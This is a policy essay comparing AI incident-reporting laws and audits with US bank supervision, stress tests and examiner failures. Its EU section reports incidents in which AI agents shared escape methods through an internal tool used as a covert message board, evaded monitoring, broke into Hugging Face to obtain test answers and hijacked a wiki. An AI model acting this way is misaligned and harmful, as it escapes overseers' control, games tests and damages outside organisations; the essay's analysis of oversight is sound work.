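California's SB 53 is unusual because it directly covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only their own staff use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of that internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so developers can include information they wouldn't want competitors to read.

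The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Officials may not know whether a thin filing reflects low risk or little testing. The published framework helps somewhat, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its promise if it committed to assessing its internal models every quarter and then filed nothing. The duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An undisclosed model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be below California's threshold but well above the EU's.

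SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, although it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If a model broke into another company's servers and nobody was hurt, its developer could argue that it had no duty to report the incident to the state.

The penalties are small for the firms concerned. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a firm with revenue of $10 billion thinks a false filing has a one in ten chance of detection, its expected fine is about $100,000 in California and up to $30 million under the EU's 3% rule. Damage to its reputation may matter more than either fine, but that damage may also be smaller if the state keeps the filing secret.

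New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul and the legislature agreed to amend it in December 2025, closely follows California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face higher penalties after a first violation. The Act assigns oversight to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and has long experience of reading confidential filings. The Act does not apply until 2027, so it has no track record yet.

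### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them on 24 August to send developers formal letters titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were "not as simple as the title may suggest". He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

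Most of the companies that received the European Commission's letters had to answer questions about copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received letters and described them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

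The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor a model's use after release

These questions are mostly about a developer's precautions. A reader with truthful answers to all of them might still not know what the developer's best internal model could do. But the AI Office could at least use the answers about outside evaluators to find out who else had tested the model and could be worth asking.

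Further requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged these insufficient. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more details in November, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

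Asking for every instance is a good way to deal with selective reporting, because the AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete answer, such as one that describes only its best-known incident. However, a company can report only the incidents it has found.

The Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked a second round of questions because the first answers were evasive or because they were full enough to suggest new questions.

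Governments need staff to read what developers file. In the spring, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that another 38 people would join to monitor AI companies.

### How Brussels learned of the Hugging Face break-in

The best test so far of European reporting came just before the AI Office gained its powers. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to the police. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

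OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to an internal cybersecurity test they were taking. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. Several copies of the model had been using an internal software tool as a message board to share ways of escaping their restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring missed this for roughly two months, until an unrelated outage revealed it. The company reset the board, but a copy that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the sharing that followed eventually led to the break-in.

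Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post". But Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both privately informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public.

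The official's version is more likely to be right about the AI Office, because the Commission would know what it had received, and Euractiv also reports that OpenAI notified the office under the AI Act. Benifei may have been speaking for the Parliament, which had no such notice. If the official is right, the AI Office had heard from OpenAI by 21 July at the latest. Neither the official nor OpenAI has given the exact date, so the public can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

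It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Küsters thinks the incident probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and Article 55 applies to models on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the Commission's inquiry as a test of the same question.

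The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, since a developer shouldn't have to file a report each time an experiment goes wrong on its own computers. It is much harder to justify once the experiment reaches somebody else's. The Commission could settle the matter with guidance, as Küsters suggests, without waiting for a court case.

OpenAI's other incidents that year exposed worse problems with the reporting system. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the company had filed a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that it had not. Because the filings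 are confidential, it is hard for outsiders to establish whether one even exists.

Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third incident. Independent researchers had found that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

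The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki and RubyGems cases show how an incident can avoid both deadlines: if nobody proves any damage, the developer can decide that it wasn't serious. But repeated escapes from a model's restrictions, even harmless ones, are important evidence of what the model could do, and officials would want to hear about them before one causes harm.

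### The cryptography notice

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in internet cryptography, although no reporting law clearly required them to. They did this before announcing the discovery on 5 December 2026. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* did not name the affected algorithms, and the companies withheld their methods.

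The government had acted before the announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. The Record reported that American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Neither the companies nor the British agency saw an immediate threat to the public.

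Keeping the methods secret was clearly right, because anyone who had them could start looking for ways to attack systems that still used the old algorithms. But it left everyone else to guess which systems were at risk. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

Like OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, the notice showed the minimum the models were capable of. It did not show how often they had failed, what else they had found, or whether they could break into a well-defended network.

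The companies also had good reasons to disclose the discovery. It reflected well on their models, and they would have taken much of the blame if a foreign government had found the same weaknesses and used them. They also could not have hidden it for long if a competitor had already found something similar. A company that discovered an embarrassing capability, such as a model's ability to evade its monitors, would have weaker reasons to report it. Governments see only the notices that companies choose to give, so they don't know how many discoveries go unreported.

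A discovery in a laboratory is not obviously a serious incident under the EU AI Act, and it is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless it leads to harm. California might learn of it weeks later in a quarterly summary. Executive Order 14110 would probably have required a report, since it covered the results of red-team tests, but the proposed quarterly schedule would also have been slow. To learn of such discoveries quickly, legislators would have to list the capabilities that developers must report and set a deadline that runs from the day their staff find one.

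### How the filings compare with a drug application

AI developers' filings contain much less raw evidence than a drug company's. The FDA receives data on each patient, while California receives a summary from AI developers. Under the 2023 American rule, developers were to report results. Of the AI rules, the EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. It requires at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

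Five random samples are enough to catch some kinds of bad test. If a broken tool spoiled 40% of the attempts, the chance that at least one of the five would show it is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. But five samples will usually miss rare successes. If a model succeeded in 2% of its attempts, the chance that the samples would include a success is 1 − 0.98^5, or just under 10%. To detect rare successes reliably, the AI Office would need the full set of transcripts, or at least the number of attempts and successes.

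No AI law requires developers to register a test before running it, the way drug companies register trials. The closest equivalents are the safety frameworks under the Code and SB 53, in which a developer describes in advance how it will assess risk and what it would treat as unacceptable. A framework usually doesn't specify the tools, prompts and number of attempts for a particular test, so a developer could try several setups and file only the most reassuring result without contradicting its framework.

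The EU and California differ most on re-analysis. The EU's AI Office can ask for the records behind a result and can evaluate a model itself. The California law gives the Office of Emergency Services neither power, so it can do little more than refer an implausible summary to the state's attorney general.

The three gaps make each other worse. Officials can't check a result without the transcripts, and even complete transcripts of the reported tests would not show which other tests the developer had run. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding European duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their computing and test results. Officials could start with a supplier's invoices to check the computing claims,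 but they would need to see the original records inside the company or run the test again to verify a test result.

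## How bank supervisors examine firms in confidence

US bank supervisors read the original records inside the companies they oversee and repeat some of the most important calculations. They have examined banks since the 1860s and keep most of their findings secret. Several agencies share the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, including most of the largest. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks and some of the banks themselves. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and state banking departments cover the rest.

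### What an examiner can see and do

Examiners may read any of a bank's accounts, loan files and internal reports and question its staff. At a national bank, they can also put officers under oath. They don't need a court order or any suspicion of wrongdoing, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Examiners normally conduct a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and healthy. In September 2026 the supervisory agencies made more community banks eligible for the longer interval, according to the Federal Reserve's (2026) record of its board's votes.

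Examiners typically review a bank's loans, which the bank has already graded by how likely each borrower is to repay. An examiner picks a sample, reads the borrowers' accounts and the bank's correspondence, and grades the loans independently. If the bank's grades are too generous, the bank has to set aside more money for losses, and the examiner will probably want to look at more loans.

Examiners work at the largest banks all year. The OCC had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The Federal Reserve's account of how it supervises large banks describes "continuous monitoring", in which examiners regularly meet executives and read the reports that managers use to run the bank. Supervisors also conduct "horizontal" examinations, asking the same questions at several banks to see which are unusual.

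Examiners rate every insured bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six subjects, known as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. They set the overall rating by judgement rather than by averaging the six, so plentiful capital need not make up for bad management. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can stop it from buying other banks.

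When examiners find a problem, they send the bank a private finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank has to correct the problem, and examiners check that it has. If it doesn't, supervisors can negotiate a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding. After that they can issue public orders, fine the bank or remove its executives.

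### Why the findings stay secret

A bank may not tell the public its own CAMELS rating. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (12 CFR Part 261, 2020) define "confidential supervisory information" to include examination reports, ratings, letters between the bank and its supervisors, and anything that would reveal their contents. This information remains the Federal Reserve's property even in the bank's own files. The bank can share it with its directors, staff, lawyers and auditors, but needs permission to show it to most other people. An outsider seeking it must show a substantial need that outweighs the need for secrecy. Anyone who receives a subpoena for it must normally decline to provide it and tell the Federal Reserve's lawyers.

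The confidentiality rules don't cover documents that a bank prepared for its own business, unless they reveal what supervisors said, so a bank can't hide a bad loan from its shareholders by showing it to an examiner.

Courts also recognise a bank examination privilege, which lets supervisors keep their opinions and advice out of lawsuits. It generally doesn't protect plain facts, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington explained that the privilege exists because supervision is a constant exchange of comments and responses, which works only if both sides are frank. A separate law lets a bank show examiners its lawyers' confidential advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Without that protection, a company facing lawsuits would have a strong reason to keep its most revealing documents from officials.

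The argument that confidentiality makes banks more candid with examiners is plausible but hard to test. US agencies have nearly always kept examinations secret, so there is little to compare them with.

The other argument for secrecy is that bad news can make a solvent bank fail. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and owes its depositors $90 million. It is solvent, but if it had to sell the loans quickly, it might get only $85 million for them, and the last depositors to withdraw would lose some of their money. Anyone who hears that examiners have given the bank a rating of 4 would therefore be wise to withdraw at once, and if enough people do so, the bank will fail even if it could have fixed its problems.

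Publishing results can also calm people. In 2009 the government tested the 19 largest banks and announced that ten of them needed a combined total of about $75 billion more capital. Barr (2025), who was then at the Treasury, describes the exercise in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* as an improvised measure to restore confidence. It worked partly because the Treasury had promised to provide any capital the banks could not raise privately. Without that promise, customers would probably have reacted very differently to a list of weak banks.

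Encouraging candour and protecting security are better reasons for keeping officials' findings about AI companies secret than preventing a run, which is a weak reason because these companies have no depositors.

Secrecy also depends on the people who move between supervisors and banks. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the New York Fed. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid New York State $50 million in 2015 and the Federal Reserve about $36 million in 2016.

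### How a stress test works

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve does it every year for large banks, in five steps:

1. Banks with at least $100 billion in assets send the Federal Reserve detailed data on their loans, securities and trading positions, in many cases loan by loan.
2. The Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell 30%, commercial property fell 39% and share prices fell 58%.
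3. It applies its own models to the banks' data to estimate income and losses over nine quarters. For many loans, the expected loss is the amount lent × the share of borrowers who default × the share of each defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover. If a bank has lent businesses $10 billion, 8% of them default and it loses 40% of each defaulted loan, it loses $320 million.
4. It finds the lowest point of the bank's capital ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.
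5. The fall in that ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's "stress capital buffer", with a minimum of 2.5%. A bank whose ratio falls by 4 points and whose dividends come to 0.6 points needs a buffer of 4.6%. With the basic requirement of 4.5%, it must hold at least 9.1%.

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in that year's stress test could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the test, and every bank stayed above the minimum.

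The bank supplies the data but does not choose the scenario or do the calculation. In this respect the test is more independent than a drug trial, which the drug company runs itself, or the capability tests that AI developers report to governments. A bank can still influence the result by sending false data, which is one reason to have examiners on site as well.

A stress test also covers only the disasters that supervisors think to include. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 largely because interest rates had risen. In its main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, the Federal Reserve assumed that rates would fall, as they usually do in a recession. The bank had grown so quickly that it had not yet taken the test, but it might well have passed.

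### Whether banks should see the supervisor's model

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its stress test models only in broad terms. From 2019 it gave more information about certain equations and showed how the models treated hypothetical loans, but it did not fully disclose the models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) worked out what a supervisor gains and loses by hiding its stress-test model from banks. Suppose the model predicts that one kind of mortgage would lose 4% in a recession, when the true figure is 10%. A bank that can read the model will buy a lot of those mortgages, because they pay well for their risk and hardly affect its test result. The supervisor will then believe the bank is much safer than it is.

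Hiding the model prevents banks from tailoring their portfolios to pass the stress test, but makes them too cautious. Suppose a bank could earn $2 million by lending to small businesses, and failing the test would cost it $10 million. It will lend only if it thinks the loans add less than a 20% chance of failing. If it can't see the model and guesses 30%, it won't lend, even if it would have passed. The supervisor can keep the model secret and make the test easier, so that the bank's guess falls to 15%. The bank will then lend, but an easier test may also pass a bank that is short of capital. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may therefore be better, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little harm.

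Bankers also complained that their capital requirements moved unpredictably from year to year and that they could not check the calculation. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that secrecy prevents anyone else from verifying the models' accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would revise the stress test, and industry groups sued it the same month for more openness and a say in the rules.

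In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), it would publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, along with the alternatives that staff had considered. The public would be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models.

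Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had earlier led supervision, opposed the package. He predicted in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that banks would game the published models and that the test would become an "ossified exercise". Part of this prediction came true almost immediately, when the Federal Reserve ran the 2026 test on largely unchanged models because the new ones were out for comment. It also froze the banks' buffers until 2027. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' current risks.

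A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, replied that examiners can guard against gaming by watching for changes in banks' portfolios. That is reasonable if examiners know which changes to look for and are willing to challenge a bank that has followed the published rules. But it means relying more on examiners' judgement just as the test becomes easier to predict.

The board adopted the final rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against. The rules closely follow the proposals, and averaging begins in 2028, as 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects them to roughly halve the yearly movement in capital requirements.

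Arithmetic gives the same figure. When a new result replaces the oldest one in a two-year average, the average moves by half the difference between them. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change in the average is half as large as the typical change in a single year's result. Averaging halves the immediate response to real changes in risk as well as to noise, so a bank that became much riskier this year would see only half of the increase in its buffer until next year's test.

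The banks' best argument for publication is that the test sets a legal requirement, and companies should normally be able to see the rules they must obey. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, proposes instead that supervisors stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. They could then change the questions every year without changing banks' requirements. This approach would also suit AI tests that lose their value when developers can train for them.

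### Evidence that supervision makes banks safer

Comparing heavily supervised banks with lightly supervised ones is misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that worry them. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the New York Fed addressed this problem in a study published in 2020, using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. From records of supervisors' time, they found that the largest banks in each district got extra attention, even allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank only twelfth in another, so they could compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision.

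One study compared the top five banks in each district, about 60 at any time, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size and type that ranked lower in their own districts. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans, steadier earnings and smaller losses in downturns, yet grew as fast and were as profitable. This is good evidence that supervisors' attention helps, but it doesn't show which part of that attention matters, and being prominent in a district might make a bank more careful for other reasons.

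John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden change in supervision. In 1983 the agency that supervised savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff left. Supervision of the region's lenders fell sharply, for reasons unrelated to how risky the lenders were. These lenders then took more risk than similar lenders elsewhere, and more of them failed.

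Supervisors can also disagree about the same bank. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that neither the bank nor the examiners choose. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied these rotations from 1996 to 2010 and found, in a 2014 paper, that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners were more likely to raise the ratings again on their next visit. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge.

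Although a tougher examiner isn't necessarily a better one, leniency seems to have done harm. In states where the gap between the two sets of ratings was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government assistance. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. They found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. Since both groups had the same legal access to the same records, the results depended heavily on what they were willing to conclude.

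### Deference at the New York Fed

The New York Fed supervised several of the companies at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a former banker who taught at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed had not done better. Beim interviewed its staff and wrote a confidential report, which became public through the official inquiry into the crisis.

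Staff told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One of them said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff also said that people feared contradicting their bosses, and that every conclusion needed so much agreement that it came out late and weak. He recommended hiring people who would speak up and rewarding them for it.

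The report mainly shows that supervisors failed to act, although their deference to banks also affected what they saw. An examiner who depends on a bank's goodwill for quick answers may stop asking questions that annoy its staff. The report relied on interviews, and staff looking back on a disaster may exaggerate how much they knew beforehand. But other evidence also suggests a failure to act. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failures of smaller banks. According to a later Federal Reserve account, the inspector general's office concluded that many examiners had identified the key risks but had not forced the banks to deal with them in time.

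### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies will repay their debts. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades in London. Its positions in these contracts tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and were so large that other traders called the man responsible the London Whale. A US Senate subcommittee published a detailed account in March 2013.

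The 65 examiners whom the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had stationed at JPMorgan Chase learned of the "London Whale" trades from newspapers in April 2012. The bank had left important figures about its Chief Investment Office, which made the trades, out of its standard reports to the OCC, and some of that office's regular reports had stopped arriving. Traders had also valued the positions too favourably, which hid part of the losses from the bank's own management. The OCC's lead examiner told Senate investigators that in 2011 the bank had briefly stopped sending daily profit and loss figures for its investment bank because Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, thought it was giving the OCC too much information.

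The examiners still had enough information to be suspicious. The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April, and the bank's reports to the OCC showed many of these breaches. In January the bank also told the OCC about a new risk model that cut the office's reported risk by nearly half. The examiners didn't question the change, and didn't notice the missing reports until after the newspaper stories. When a bank stops sending a monthly report, examiners have a reason to visit the office that produces it.

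Examiners mostly failed to see the problem behind JPMorgan's London Whale trading losses, and the bank was mainly to blame for that. They could have demanded any record, but they first had to know it was worth demanding. Supervisors also missed chances to look. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had planned several years earlier to examine the office that made the trades, but never did, and had not told the OCC about its concerns. Regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in September 2013, and the bank admitted breaking securities law.

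### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $212 billion in assets when it failed. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. Most of the deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit.

Rising interest rates reduce the price of existing bonds. If a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and new ones start to pay 4%, its price falls from $100 to about $80. By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value this way, nearly as much as its shareholders' funds of about $16 billion. The bank published both figures. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on other bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw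 more than $100 billion on 10 March, when the state closed the bank.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by Barr, of its own supervision. It waived confidentiality for much of the file, so the public could compare what examiners found with what they did about it.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The bank had basic weaknesses in managing liquidity | Issued six findings, but kept the liquidity rating satisfactory |
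| May 2022 | Its risk management was "not effective" | Issued three findings |
| From July 2022 | It repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Accepted that the shortfall was "operational" |
| August 2022 | Its weaknesses were widespread | Downgraded it for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Its forecasts of interest rate risk were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned another downgrade |
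| March 2023 | It had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks | Had not finished the downgrade or delivered a memorandum of understanding after more than seven months' work |

Supervisors didn't treat the bank's interest rate risk as important until late 2022, although it had broken its own limits on that risk on and off since 2017. They also judged its funding by a standard measure that counted most large uninsured deposits as stable, even though these were the most likely to be withdrawn.

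Examiners had raised many problems, but often on other subjects. By a count of the Federal Reserve's list, 13 of the 31 open findings were about technology and data, six were about liquidity and only one was about interest rates. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared such examinations to management consulting, and argued that supervisors needed to focus on core financial risks rather than simply be tougher. The criticism is partly fair, since a bank can have poor password controls for years without failing. But the liquidity findings were about a core risk, and supervisors issued them 16 months before the run.

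The main problem was that supervisors failed to act. They knew that the bank's risk management was poor, that it was losing deposits and that it was failing its own tests. The most alarming number, the loss on its bonds, was in its public accounts. More access to the bank's records would probably have made little difference.

Supervisors were slow to act partly because the bank's growth had moved it from a team of about eight to a new team of 20, who inherited satisfactory ratings and hesitated to contradict them so soon. Staff also said in interviews that, after a policy change in 2018, their superiors pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting. Local supervisors usually sought agreement from Washington before changing a rating. Fourteen years after Beim's report, the Federal Reserve again criticised itself for waiting for consensus.

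A mistaken downgrade does much less harm than mistakenly closing a bank, so supervisors should have needed much less evidence for a downgrade. In 1991, Congress had tried to limit this kind of delay with a law that requires supervisors to intervene when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. But Silicon Valley Bank stayed well above those levels until the week it failed, because the rules let it exclude losses on its bonds from its capital. If the law had counted those losses, supervisors would probably have had to act in the autumn of 2022.

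## Auditors and examiners inside AI companies

A tester runs the model a company hands over and records how the model behaves. An auditor or examiner studies the company itself by reading internal results, watching staff carry out procedures and asking them questions. Auditors are usually private firms that the company pays. Examiners are officials, and a resident examiner works at the company all year, as examiners do at the largest banks.

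Testers can assess only the models a company submits, but an examiner inside the company can find undisclosed models by asking engineers which models they use and noting any unfamiliar names.

Auditors can also look for an undisclosed training run in computing records, but the records have to be very complete. On Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, a training run of 10^26 operations would take only about 2.7% of the chips' time over 90 days. If an auditor accounted for 95% of that time, the remaining 5% would still be enough for nearly two such runs.

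Internal test results are also only as reliable as the company's efforts to elicit the model's capabilities. Auditors can notice weak tests, but someone still has to run better ones.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

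1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

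The auditors therefore report to the company's board. None of the four layers includes a report to the government, so officials will only learn what an auditor found if the company tells them.

Undisclosed models seem to be in scope because the controls apply during training. But the auditor assesses the controls rather than what a model can do, so a company with excellent monitoring and a very dangerous model could still receive a good audit.

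The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

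In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then too, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

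Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before the board's review, and the company might not settle the audit standards until the day of the review. Boards will probably hear more about plans than findings at their first meetings.

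The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor adds that careful firms need rules to protect them from cheaper, careless ones. Both writers would gain business from such rules, but the problem they describe is real. For example, if a company could approach five auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of being willing to accept thin evidence, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

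### What METR saw

Outside reviewers have already examined some developers' internal evidence. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, would sabotage its work or otherwise act against its wishes. Anthropic judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low but not completely negligible. It withheld some sensitive passages from the public but gave METR the full text.

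METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. This result is useful because a reader of the public version could not tell whether the missing passages weakened the case. However, METR reviewed an argument that Anthropic had written, using evidence that Anthropic had chosen. It did not search the company's systems for models or incidents that the report had left out. The report also covered the summer's models, and Anthropic had released stronger ones by the time it came out.

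An earlier review, of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, combined testing with a little auditing. METR ran the model before its release and read its written reasoning. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model, which METR could not have answered through testing alone. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes it considered, such as greatly speeding up AI research. But because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication. Even if an auditor in that position is honest, readers have to trust that the company removed nothing important.

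Both reviews were voluntary. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked Congress to make independent audits compulsory.

### How much assurance an audit gives

An "audit" can mean a week of reading documents or years of continuous inspection. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers could tell such audits apart.

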